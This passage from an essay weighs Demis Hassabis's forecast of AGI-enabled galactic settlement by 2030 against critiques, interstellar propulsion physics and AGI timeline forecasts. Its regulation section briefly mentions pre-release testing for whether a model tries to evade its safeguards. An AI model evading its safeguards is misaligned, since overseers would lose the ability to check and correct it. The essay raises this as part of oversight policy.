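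Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, argues in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025) that stories about a future in space lend moral weight to what technology companies want now. If trillions of people could one day live among the stars, anything that helps the companies move faster looks like a service to humanity, and anyone who wants to tax or regulate them seems to be standing in the way. In a passage that Bacchus (2025) quotes, Becker writes that billionaires call their visions of the future inevitable so that people forget they could choose a different one, and that they use the promise of those visions "to expand their power here and now".

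Becker also thinks these futures are impossible. One of his examples is Elon Musk's proposal to melt the Martian ice caps with nuclear weapons to thicken the atmosphere enough for people to live there. The caps don't contain nearly enough frozen gas, and Musk repeated the idea after scientists told him so, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Um, No, We’re Not Colonizing Mars*. The planetary scientists Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards calculated in 2018 that vaporizing the caps would only roughly double Mars's air pressure, to 1.2 percent of Earth's.

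The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* that many people writing about AI similarly treat a radically changed near future as settled, then judge the present only by whether it leads there. He objects that nobody can see the future of AI.

Hassabis may not belong with the people Becker attacks. Undark (2025) lists Musk, Jeff Bezos, Marc Andreessen, Sam Altman, Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among Becker's targets. Hassabis doesn't own a rocket company, although Google bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015. He also doesn't call his future inevitable. His WIRED answer had two conditions, and in the July essay he wrote that "the future is not yet written", as The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* reports. But the sentence with the date has no condition, so a reader who sees only that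 sentence gets the kind of claim Becker complains about.

### Record, warnings and regulation

In Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025), Becker says that the executives promoting space colonies have little or no expertise in engineering or astrophysics and treat money as proof of knowledge. This is unfair to Hassabis on AI. Before AlphaFold, his laboratory built AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. He also gave AlphaFold away when he could have charged for it. His opinion about when AGI will arrive therefore deserves some weight. But he has no comparable record in spacecraft, so his expertise is least useful for judging the claim about colonizing the galaxy, which is the part of his prediction that made the news.

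He also gave Levy the same two warnings he had given Perrigo, about misuse and loss of control, which a pure salesman might have avoided. He asked for regulation that could adapt quickly and would apply internationally. He was much more reassuring about jobs, saying that new technology has usually created new and better ones, though he allowed that it might be different this time. His answer about jobs is a weak defence against the charge of misleading people, since it was another reassurance.

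The July 2026 essay is better evidence. In it, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for the most advanced models, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded, federally supervised organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and perhaps later by law. Testers would check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tries to evade its safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, the body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary, and it would exempt startups' and universities' less advanced models so that big companies could not use it to hold back small ones.

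A company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to ask for an agency that could delay its products, but asking carries little risk before there is a law. Some people who worry about AI found the proposal much too weak, and Zvi Mowshowitz collects their reactions in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the testers found a dangerous model, though the power to coordinate a slowdown partly answers this. His sharper complaint was that Hassabis writes "experts disagree" without telling readers that some put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5 percent and others at 50 percent or more.

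This second complaint also applies to the galaxy prediction. Hassabis gave WIRED a year for the good outcome, but a few weeks earlier he had refused to give TIME a probability for the bad one. He may have had honest reasons both times. But people remember numbers, and someone who knew only his public statements would remember 2030 as the year galactic colonization begins, but nothing as definite about the danger.

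Hassabis's good intentions also don't bind Google. When he sold DeepMind, he made Google promise, as a condition of the sale, that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes. Perrigo wrote in the introduction to the TIME interview that ten years later Google had dropped the promise and was selling AI services, including DeepMind's work, to armed forces. Mowshowitz reports that Google has since agreed to let the US military use its models for practically anything, including autonomous weapons, and that the researcher Alex Turner resigned after failing to prevent it. Since Google dropped a promise it had made to Hassabis, his hope that everybody will share in radical abundance doesn't guarantee that they will.

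Hassabis's commercial motive does not make his prediction false. It matters when there is little other evidence and people have to take his word for it. Anyone can check the distance to Proxima Centauri or the price of rocket fuel without trusting him. It is harder for outsiders to judge how soon his laboratory will build AGI, so his financial stake is a good reason to compare his forecast with those of people who have none.

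The accusation of distraction is also hard to prove. Google spends its money on data centres rather than starships, and one remark in a magazine does not divert money from the poor. When Abernathy protested in 1969, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, told him that he would cancel the launch if that could end poverty. Paine had a point, because the money was already spent and the rocket was ready. The promise could do more harm by making people patient. A voter who expects free energy in a few years has less reason to accept a carbon tax today, so the promise itself could weaken the resolve that Levy worried about.

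### Would settling the galaxy be a good thing?

Hassabis takes for granted that people should colonize the galaxy. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would make the destruction of humanity more likely. He begins with the long-range missile, which he counts as space technology because it crosses space to reach its target. It has made nuclear war faster and harder to stop.

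Deudney expects colonies to add to the danger. Settlers on Mars and the asteroids would live far apart under very different conditions, and their descendants might eventually become different species. They would have many reasons to quarrel and few common institutions to restrain them. They could also carry out dangerous research where no government on Earth could inspect it. Anyone able to move asteroids for mining could also aim one at a planet. Carl Sagan, whose idea of waking up the universe inspires Hassabis, and the astronomer Steven Ostro gave the same warning about asteroids in 1994. Deudney would keep the satellites that monitor the climate and help verify arms treaties, but give up colonization for the foreseeable future.

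The equipment for travelling to the stars would be a far more dangerous weapon than an asteroid, which may take years to arrive and which the victims could see coming and push away. The heaviest probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan weighs 35 tonnes and leaves at half the speed of light, so it would carry as much energy as about 116,000 megatons of TNT, dozens of times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. If somebody fired one at the Earth from the swarm near Mercury when the planets were closest, it would arrive about five minutes after the light from its launch. A civilization that can send ships to other stars therefore needs very reliable control over whoever runs the launchers.

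The usual reply is that if people lived on several worlds, a disaster on one would not kill everybody. This may be true in the long run, but Deudney's danger would probably arrive first. A settlement can't protect anybody until it can survive without supplies from Earth, which could take a million people or machines that could do all their work. The first asteroid miners would be able to steer rocks long before that.

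Bostrom gave the best-known argument for settling space in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumed that ten billion people could live around an average star and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, so the supercluster could support 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each lived for a century, about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> people would be born every second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10<sup>14</sup>. Ellery repeats this estimate as the number of lives lost with every second of delay.

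Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses them all. By his reckoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Waiting a century would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one chance in ten million. On his argument, the safety of the AI that is supposed to make settling the galaxy possible matters far more than whether settlement begins in 2030 or 2130.

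So Deudney and Bostrom disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both put survival before speed. If Deudney is right that settlement itself would raise the risk of extinction, then by Bostrom's own arithmetic it would be better to wait until somebody has found a way to prevent that. Their remaining disagreement is partly ethical. Bostrom's figures matter only to people who think that creating more happy lives makes the world better, and many philosophers think that morality is about making people happy and gives us no reason to create more happy people.

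Critics also worry about how such enormous numbers affect present decisions. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, The New Republic's hostile review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that the troubles of people alive today seem almost negligible beside so many future lives, and that this can excuse great sacrifices now. The worry is reasonable, but some longtermists recommend caution. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, where MacAskill works, lists delaying decisions about the governance of space and slowing the explosive growth of AI among the ways to keep humanity's options open.

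Some reasons for going don't depend on counting people. Fitzgerald, in *Becoming the gardeners of the galaxy*, wants uncrewed probes to carry engineered microbes to lifeless planets, where evolution could take over. He considers failure less serious than succeeding selfishly, by remaking the galaxy in humanity's image or by leaving the future of life to machines. His plan would avoid all the problems with human bodies, but it isn't what Hassabis promised, and nobody could reverse it if the microbes harmed life already there.

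Whether humans should settle the galaxy bears only indirectly on whether Hassabis is right that they will. If Deudney persuaded enough governments that settlement was undesirable, they could forbid it, and the prediction would fail. Hassabis's statement that humans will settle the galaxy doesn't allow for the possibility that they will decide against it.

### How to promise a utopia

The philosopher Stephen Cave, academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, thinks people do need visions of this kind. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, published by the DeepMind Institute, Cave (2026) argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. He draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century and recommends a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope,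 with AGI helping create the conditions for people to flourish.

Hassabis's dated promise of abundance has a close parallel in the programme the Soviet Communist Party adopted in 1961, which promised citizens material abundance by 1980. They didn't get it, and they couldn't vote out the people who had promised it. Hassabis has no such power over anybody and doesn't ask people to give up their freedom to reach the stars, but his date was also much more precise than his knowledge could justify.

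Hassabis's vision is hopeful, and his conditions add some humility. Fourteen of his colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, are more careful, conceding in a paper about the path from AGI to superintelligence that "the future is unpredictable", according to *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that "nobody in the world knows for sure" what will happen next. Had he told WIRED that people might one day be able to travel to the stars, and would then have to decide whether to go, Fortune would probably have run a different headline, and he would have met Cave's standard and answered most of these objections.

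## How far cheap energy can carry a spacecraft

Physicists can calculate what a ship would need to reach the stars. A useful starting point is Voyager 1, which left in 1977 and has travelled farther than anything else people have launched. According to NASA, it reached a distance of one light-day, or 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026, so a radio signal now takes 24 hours to get there.

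Voyager 1 moves at about 17 kilometres per second, fast enough to go from London to New York in five and a half minutes. At that speed, the 40 trillion kilometres to Proxima Centauri take 2.4 trillion seconds, or about 75,000 years. (Voyager isn't heading for Proxima, and its plutonium generator will be too weak to run the instruments long before it gets near any star.)

According to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026), a probe would have to fly at 25,000 km/s to arrive in 50 years. That is 8.5% of the speed of light and about 1,500 times as fast as Voyager. Hassabis expects cheap energy to lead to such travel, but whether it can depends on how the ship gets the energy.

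### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing material backward. It has to carry that material with it, so most of the fuel it burns early in the flight goes into accelerating the fuel it will burn later. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the resulting equation in 1903:

Δv = v<sub>e</sub> × ln(M<sub>i</sub> / M<sub>f</sub>)

Here Δv is the change in the rocket's speed, and v<sub>e</sub> is the exhaust velocity, the speed at which the rocket expels its propellant. The mass ratio, M<sub>i</sub>/M<sub>f</sub>, is the rocket's mass with full tanks divided by its mass with empty ones. The logarithm, ln, grows slowly, so a little more speed takes a lot more propellant.

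Hydrogen and oxygen, the fuel that Hassabis wants to make from seawater, give an exhaust velocity of about 4.5 km/s, roughly the highest of any chemical fuel. At that exhaust velocity, a rocket's starting mass must double for every additional 3.1 km/s of speed.

| Change in speed | What it achieves | Mass ratio with hydrogen and oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 km/s | Low Earth orbit to a path towards Mars | 2.2 |
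| 8.7 km/s | Low Earth orbit to a path out of the Solar System | 7 |
| 9.4 km/s | The ground to low Earth orbit, including losses | 8 |
| 20.7 km/s | Slightly more than Voyager 1's present speed | 100 |
| 2,998 km/s | 1% of the speed of light | about 10<sup>289</sup> |

Most real rockets have a mass ratio below 20. (Bailer-Jones gives 13.5 km/s for a mass ratio of 100, but that speed corresponds to a ratio of 20.) Rockets have stages so that they can drop empty tanks on the way, which helps, but the starting mass still grows exponentially with speed.

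The last row comes from dividing 2,998 by 4.5, which gives 666, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power. The visible universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Bambi (2025), in *An interstellar mission to the closest black hole?*, finds that a hydrogen-oxygen rocket able to reach 10% of the speed of light would outweigh the visible universe even if its payload were a single proton. The same is true at 1%. If all the ordinary matter in the visible universe, about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms, could be turned into rocket fuel and burned to push a one-tonne probe, the probe would reach about 520 km/s and still need some 2,500 years to get to Proxima.

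So seawater fuel could make travel practical across much of the Solar System, where each leg of a trip requires a change in speed of a few kilometres per second and a ship can refuel on the way. Even if the fuel were free, it could not take anyone to the stars in less than tens of thousands of years, because its weight limits how fast a ship can go.

A better chemical engine wouldn't change this. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases about 13 million joules per kilogram of propellant. If all of that energy went into the exhaust, the exhaust would move at about 5.1 km/s, and the mass ratio for reaching 1% of the speed of light would still be about 10<sup>255</sup>. The strength of chemical bonds limits the exhaust speed, and existing engines are already close to that limit.

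### The energy bill for a starship

Whatever engine a ship uses, it has to acquire kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. Ten percent of the speed of light is about 30 million metres per second. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at that speed therefore carries

½ × 10<sup>6</sup> kg × (3 × 10<sup>7</sup> m/s)<sup>2</sup> = 4.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules.

The world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Getting the ship up to speed would take three-quarters of a year's supply, not counting losses or the energy needed to stop.

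| Speed of a 1,000-tonne ship | Time to Proxima Centauri | Kinetic energy, as a share of world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s, like Voyager 1 | 75,000 years | 8 seconds |
| 1% of the speed of light | 424 years | less than 3 days |
| 10% of the speed of light | 42 years | 9 months |
| 99% of the speed of light | 4.3 years | about 900 years |

The last figure is so high because kinetic energy rises without limit as a ship approaches the speed of light.

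At $50 per megawatt-hour, 4.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules would cost about $6 trillion. Hassabis's argument is much stronger for this ship than for launches from Earth, where fuel costs almost nothing compared with the rocket. If energy became ten times cheaper, the builders would save more than $5 trillion.

A thousand tonnes is also very little for a ship with people on it. Turyshev's Mars settlement has 30 tonnes of equipment per resident. At that rate, the ship could carry only about 33 people, even if the engine and radiation shielding weighed nothing. Marin and Beluffi's minimum crew of 98 would need nearly 3,000 tonnes of equipment and three times the energy.

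The world could therefore afford the energy for a small starship if it became rich enough, but the ship would have to either carry that energy as fuel or receive it in a beam from home.

### What nuclear fuel can and cannot do

Per kilogram, fission releases about 6 million times as much energy as chemical fuel and fusion about 25 million times as much, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026). Antimatter, which turns entirely into energy when it meets ordinary matter, releases about 6 billion times as much. But exhaust velocity grows only with the square root of the energy per kilogram, so fusion exhaust is at most twice as fast as fission exhaust. Bailer-Jones calculates that if all the nuclear energy went into the exhaust, it would leave at about 5% of the speed of light.

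No engine comes close to that yet. The table compares the main options, including two starship designs. Project Daedalus was a British study of the 1970s, and Breakthrough Starshot is a plan announced in 2016 to push tiny probes with lasers. The first three rows assume a mass ratio of 20, and none of the craft stops at its destination.

| Propulsion | Top speed | Time to Proxima | Mass and power | Readiness |
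|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 13.5 km/s | 94,000 years | Any size | In routine use |
| Nuclear thermal | 30 km/s | 42,000 years | Reactor of about 1 gigawatt | Tested on the ground in the 1960s |
| Nuclear electric | 300 km/s | More than 4,000 years | Limited by power per kilogram | Electric engines fly on solar power; reactors are small |
| Fission fragments | About 1,300 km/s | About 1,000 years | 110-tonne engine, 1 gigawatt | Design on paper |
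| Fusion pulses (Daedalus) | 12.3% of the speed of light | About 36 years | More than 50,000 tonnes, 42,000 gigawatts | Design on paper |
| Laser sail (Starshot) | 20% of the speed of light | 21 years | A few grams, 100-gigawatt laser | Laboratory tests of parts |

A nuclear thermal engine uses a reactor to heat hydrogen, which shoots out of a nozzle as in an ordinary rocket. American engineers ran such engines in the 1960s under the NERVA programme. The fuel and the engine melt if the temperature goes much above 3,000 kelvin, so the exhaust velocity can't exceed about 10 km/s. That is twice the exhaust velocity of a chemical rocket and would help on trips to Mars, but a ship would still need a mass ratio of 10<sup>130</sup> to reach 1% of the speed of light.

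A nuclear electric engine avoids the melting problem. Its reactor makes electricity, which accelerates charged atoms to perhaps 100 km/s, and a more powerful design could go higher. The difficulty is the weight of the reactor and of the radiators that get rid of its waste heat. Centauri Dreams' *Getting There Quickly* (2022) gives a formula for the minimum power a ship needs if it accelerates for a third of the trip, coasts for a third and brakes for a third:

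P/M = 4.8 × S<sup>2</sup> / T<sup>3</sup>

P/M is the power in watts per kilogram of ship, T is the travel time in years, and S is the distance in astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Proxima is about 268,000 astronomical units away. A ship would need about 345 watts per kilogram to get there and stop in 1,000 years, and engine losses would roughly triple that. Kilopower, a small space reactor that NASA designed in the 2010s, would produce about 7 watts per kilogram of reactor, not counting the mass of the rest of the ship. Because the power needed is inversely proportional to the cube of the travel time, a 100-year trip would take 1,000 times as much power per kilogram as a 1,000-year trip.

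When a uranium or plutonium atom splits, the pieces, called fission fragments, fly off at several percent of the speed of light. In a normal reactor they stop inside the fuel and heat it. If the fuel were a fine dust, many would escape, and a magnetic field could direct them out the back of the ship. A design from 2012 has an exhaust velocity of 5,170 km/s, but its thrust is so low that Bailer-Jones considers a 1,000-year trip to Proxima rather optimistic.

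In Project Orion, American researchers also planned a ship that would be pushed by small nuclear bombs exploding behind a thick plate at its back. They flew models powered by conventional explosives. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space, which ended the project, and Bailer-Jones thinks this was fortunate.

### Daedalus and the fusion rocket

Engineers from the British Interplanetary Society designed the Daedalus probe to carry 450 tonnes of instruments past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. Nearly all of the probe's mass would be fuel, in pellets of up to three grams. Beams of electrons would compress and heat each pellet until it fused and released 170 billion joules, and a magnetic field would direct the debris backward at 3.3% of the speed of light. The engine would do this 250 times a second. While the larger pellets lasted, it would release more than twice the power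 humanity uses. After four years the probe would be moving at 12.3% of the speed of light, and would reach the star about 50 years after leaving.

So far, each pellet that the National Ignition Facility has heated with lasers has released about ten thousand times less energy than Daedalus would need from each of its pellets. The facility fires once or twice a day, whereas Daedalus would have to fire more than 20 million times a day. Daedalus would also be too far away for people to repair, though its own robots might be able to.

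Even if fusion power plants succeed, they would help less than Hassabis's argument suggests. SPARC and most other planned reactors will fuse deuterium with tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen. Neutrons carry most of the energy from that reaction, and a magnetic field can't steer them out of a nozzle because they have no electric charge. Daedalus would instead fuse deuterium with helium-3. Both products of that reaction are charged, but it needs a higher temperature, and there is hardly any helium-3 on Earth. The solar wind has left some in the Moon's soil, but miners would have to dig up enormous quantities of soil to collect it.

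Weight also matters more in a starship engine than in a power plant on the ground. Bailer-Jones describes a proposed engine, the direct fusion drive, that would use a compact reactor to heat deuterium. Its exhaust could in theory reach 5% of the speed of light, but even the power per kilogram that its designers are aiming for is far too low for a starship. A fusion plant could therefore make electricity cheaply enough to satisfy Hassabis and still be too heavy for its power to drive a starship.

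### Starshot and the laser sail

A ship pushed by a laser back home doesn't have to carry propellant, so the rocket equation doesn't limit it. Light pushes on whatever it hits, and it pushes a mirror twice as hard as a surface that absorbs it, because the mirror sends the light back. The American physicist Robert Forward suggested in 1962 that a laser could drive a sail to the stars, as *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) recounts. The push is tiny for the power it takes. A 100-gigawatt beam, which needs the output of about a hundred large power stations, pushes a perfect mirror with about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of a 68-kilogram person.

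That force would take about 1,400 years to bring a 1,000-tonne ship to 10% of the speed of light, even if the beam stayed on target all that time. But it can accelerate a gram very quickly, so the investor Yuri Milner proposed a probe about as heavy as a paperclip when he launched Breakthrough Starshot in 2016. Lasers on the ground would push its four-metre sail for about ten minutes and bring it to 20% of the speed of light.

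The acceleration has to happen that fast because laser beams spread. Bailer-Jones considers a ten-gram sail and a one-megawatt laser, about the most powerful that can run for long periods. By the time the sail reached 1% of the speed of light, it would be well beyond Neptune, where a beam from a ten-metre telescope would be more than 800 kilometres wide. Almost all the light would miss the sail. A far more powerful laser can finish accelerating the sail while it is still close, but this requires an array of telescopes about a kilometre across.

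Cheap energy would make very little difference to Starshot, because the lasers cost far more than the electricity. Running them at 100 gigawatts for ten minutes would take 17 gigawatt-hours, or about $830,000 of electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, before losses in the lasers. In Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, the physicist Kelvin Long, who worked on the project, puts the lasers' present cost at $100 per watt, or $10 trillion in total. He thinks the price has to fall to between one and five cents per watt, for a total of $1 billion to $5 billion.

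If lasers got cheaper as fast as solar panels did in the 2010s, by 90% in ten years, this would take 33 to 40 years. Long expects a launch in perhaps 30 or 40 years, which counted from 2025 means between 2055 and 2065. The probe would then fly for 21 years, and its signal would take four more to come back, so the first data would arrive between about 2080 and 2090. Bambi is more hopeful. He expects the cost of a similar array to fall from about €1 trillion today to €1 billion in 20 to 30 years if the trend of the past 20 years continues.

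Starshot's executive director, Pete Worden, told Scientific American that the programme was on hold and that he was trying to pass parts of it to others. Milner had pledged $100 million, but most of it never arrived. Philip Lubin, one of the plan's originators, says his group received less than $200,000 over eight years. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, objects to the magazine's account. He led the project's sail team for several years and says the organizers paused the project in 2024 after its first phase had done its job, which was to look for problems nobody could solve. He estimates that phase cost $25 million.

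Benford and Scientific American disagree more about the word "failed" than about the technology. The magazine also reports that the teams found nothing technically wrong with the basic plan. Benford places the results at level 2 on a nine-level readiness scale, which means that solutions exist as concepts but still need experiments. Starshot has not funded those experiments or published its final report.

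According to the Russian article *Скорость света на 20%* (2026), researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Caltech and UCLA presented a sail film in July 2026 that weighs less than a gram per square metre, reflects more than half of the laser light and absorbs less than 4%. The article's subheading claims that the film can withstand the pressure of a 100-gigawatt laser, but heat would be a bigger problem than pressure. If a four-metre sail absorbed 4% of such a beam, it would have to reach about 7,000 °C to radiate the energy away, and no solid survives that temperature. It would stay below 1,200 °C only if it absorbed less than a hundredth of a percent of the beam. The researchers plan to work on heat resistance next.

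The sail also has to stay on the beam. An error of less than a millimetre between the centre of the light and the sail's centre of mass could tip the sail over and throw it off course, according to *Project Setu* (2026). Benford says his colleagues found shapes and materials that, in theory, should correct such errors by themselves. Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* reports that engineers at Cornell University released small sails from the International Space Station in December 2025. They tested how the sails unfold and whether the tiny satellites attached to them could send data, but did not push the sails with a laser.

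Sending the data back to Earth may be harder still. Bailer-Jones calculates that a 10-watt laser with a one-metre transmitter at Proxima would deliver about two photons a second to a ten-metre telescope on Earth, and a probe of a few grams could hardly carry even that equipment. An array of telescopes could collect more light. Mason Peck, an engineer who joined Starshot at the beginning, would be happy with a single bit of data, such as whether a planet's air contains a certain amount of oxygen.

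### Stopping at the destination

Neither Daedalus nor Starshot would stop at its destination, so neither could deliver settlers. Daedalus would cover the distance from the Earth to the Sun in a little over an hour, so after 50 years of flight it would have hours or days to photograph its target.

In space nothing slows a ship down unless it brings an engine or finds something to push against. A rocket that stops has to change its speed twice by the same amount, and by the rocket equation this squares the mass ratio. Suppose a fusion ship has an exhaust velocity of 5% of the speed of light and has to bring 1,000 tonnes, including its engine and empty tanks, to another star at 10%:

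- To fly past, it needs a mass ratio of *e*<sup>2</sup>, or 7.4. It leaves with 6,400 tonnes of fuel, and its exhaust carries away about 1.2 years' worth of the world's energy use.
- To stop, it needs a mass ratio of *e*<sup>4</sup>, or 55. It leaves with about 54,000 tonnes of fuel, and its exhaust carries away about ten years' worth.

At Daedalus's lower exhaust velocity, a ship that stops at its destination would weigh about 430,000 tonnes at departure. Armstrong and Sandberg's launchers would avoid the squaring of the mass ratio, but they need power from a Dyson swarm.

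A ship could also brake against the thin gas between the stars. A loop of superconducting wire carrying a large current would create a magnetic field that pushes on charged particles and gradually slows the ship. Bailer-Jones reports that such a magnetic sail could work in principle. It would be tens or hundreds of kilometres wide and weigh tonnes, which is too heavy for a Starshot probe, though a heavy ship could carry one. Bambi also does not resolve how a gram-sized probe could get into orbit at the end of its trip.

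A ship carrying people would have to be heavy and able to stop at its destination, which is the hardest combination. Even a successful Starshot would prove little about sending people, because they could not survive its acceleration of about ten thousand times Earth's gravity, and a gentler push would need a much longer or stronger beam. Accelerating a ship to 10% of the speed of light with a laser sail also takes ten times as much energy as the ship gains. To bring 1,000 tonnes to that speed in ten years, the lasers would have to deliver about 14 trillion watts, nearly three-quarters of the power humanity uses.

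### What better engineering could change

None of these designs violates a law of physics. Engineers could in time build cheaper lasers, lighter reactors, faster fusion engines and sails that absorb less light. Diffraction will always spread a laser beam, but a wider array can compensate. A milligram grain of dust would hit a ship moving at 10% of the speed of light with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. But grains that large are rare, and Bailer-Jones cites simulations in which a centimetre of graphite or quartz protects a probe from all but the largest grains. Nobody has tested this with real dust at such speeds.

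With a perfect engine, five tonnes of fuel, half antimatter and half ordinary matter, would supply the 4.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules the 1,000-tonne ship needs. But antimatter doesn't occur naturally in useful amounts, and physicists have made only billionths of a gram. Making it always takes at least as much energy as it gives back, and today's accelerators use vastly more. Very cheap energy would help more with antimatter than with any other fuel, but someone would still have to invent a way to make tonnes of it and store it safely.

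Other limits are fixed. A ship can't have less kinetic energy than its mass and speed require, chemical fuel can't release more energy than its bonds contain, and nothing can travel through space faster than light. Science fiction writers get around the light-speed limit with warp drives and wormholes. Bailer-Jones leaves these out because they go beyond proven physics, and a forecast for 2030 can't rely on them either.

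Speed may also matter less than most designers assume. Bailer-Jones asks whether a probe has to arrive within a human lifetime, since people already benefit from work their ancestors began. At 1% of the speed of light, a ship needs a hundredth of the energy it would need at 10%. That relaxes the demands on the engine, but a crew would spend more than four centuries on the way and face the problems of air, births and spare parts that Robinson and the Weinersmiths describe.

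### Crossing the galaxy

At 10% of the speed of light, a ship would take about a million years to cross the Milky Way, more than three times the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. At Voyager's speed, the crossing would take nearly 1.8 billion years.

Settlers would need longer, because they would have to stop and build. If they moved ten light-years at a time, each trip would take a century. If each new settlement then needed 400 years before it could send out its own ships, reaching the far side of the galaxy, about 75,000 light-years from the Sun, would take 7,500 steps and nearly 4 million years. This is at the fast end of the estimates Wiley collected. Faster ships would save less than a fifth of that time, because settlers would spend most of it building.

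Travellers near the speed of light would age more slowly than people at home. At 99% of the speed of light, crossing the galaxy would take about 14,000 years on the ship's clocks and 101,000 on Earth's. At 10%, the travellers would age only half a percent more slowly.

Colonizing the galaxy would therefore take at least hundreds of thousands of years, and 2030 could only be the start. The first ship would have to be nearly finished by now to leave that year, but no engine that could take people to another star has got beyond a design on paper.

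## Whether intelligence is what space travel lacks

Hassabis would probably reply that AGI could invent the missing engine. For that to matter around 2030, AGI would have to arrive by about then and make large physical projects much faster. Arrival by then looks more likely now than when he spoke to WIRED, but there is much less reason to think that AGI would speed up construction enough.

### How forecasts of AGI have moved

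In June 2025 Hassabis gave AGI even odds of arriving between 2030 and 2035. That December he still said it was five to ten years away, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. By May 2026 he expected it around 2030 and told Axios that 2029 was possible. In an October interview carried by the Indian newspaper Mint, he said two to three years and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The far end of his range had moved from 2035 to 2029 in sixteen months.

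According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis said in April that AI systems still lose track of information over long tasks, make elementary mistakes in reasoning, and don't keep learning from new experience. He also admitted to Axios that he had used "a little bit provocative" language to get governments and economists to prepare. He meant phrases such as "foothills of the singularity" rather than his dates, but the admission is a good reason to look at other people's forecasts too.

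The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts even faster. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather have without any human researchers than have the world's best researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which is at least close to what Hassabis means by AGI. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the group thinks somebody should.

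Their main reason was a report by METR, a group that tests AI systems. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in earlier years, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast was also plausible, and that AI itself caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI sped up progress 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

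Outsiders can't check the most important step, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. If they are right, much of Anthropic's progress came from spending more, and progress will slow when spending does.

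Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the fall in solar prices, thinks the forecasters are measuring the wrong thing. They usually rate an AI system by how long a person would need to do the longest task it can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work at their companies. The AI succeeded four times out of five on tasks of up to 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam thinks the gap exists because benchmarks use tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the vague and messy ones that fill a working day.

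A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every four months, its performance on real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months, so the gap alone would delay AGI by less than two years. Naam's finding about growth is more damaging, because OpenAI's real-world figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

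Naam had also argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that AI's self-improvement won't run away. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each split atom causes less than one further split on average. He still expects extremely fast progress, and he says he could be wrong.

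Hassabis's claim requires only AGI, though, not an intelligence explosion, and steady progress at the present pace could plausibly produce AGI by 2030 or a few years later. But if AGI arrives when he now expects, between October 2028 and October 2029, it will have only 14 to 26 months to work before the end of 2030.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

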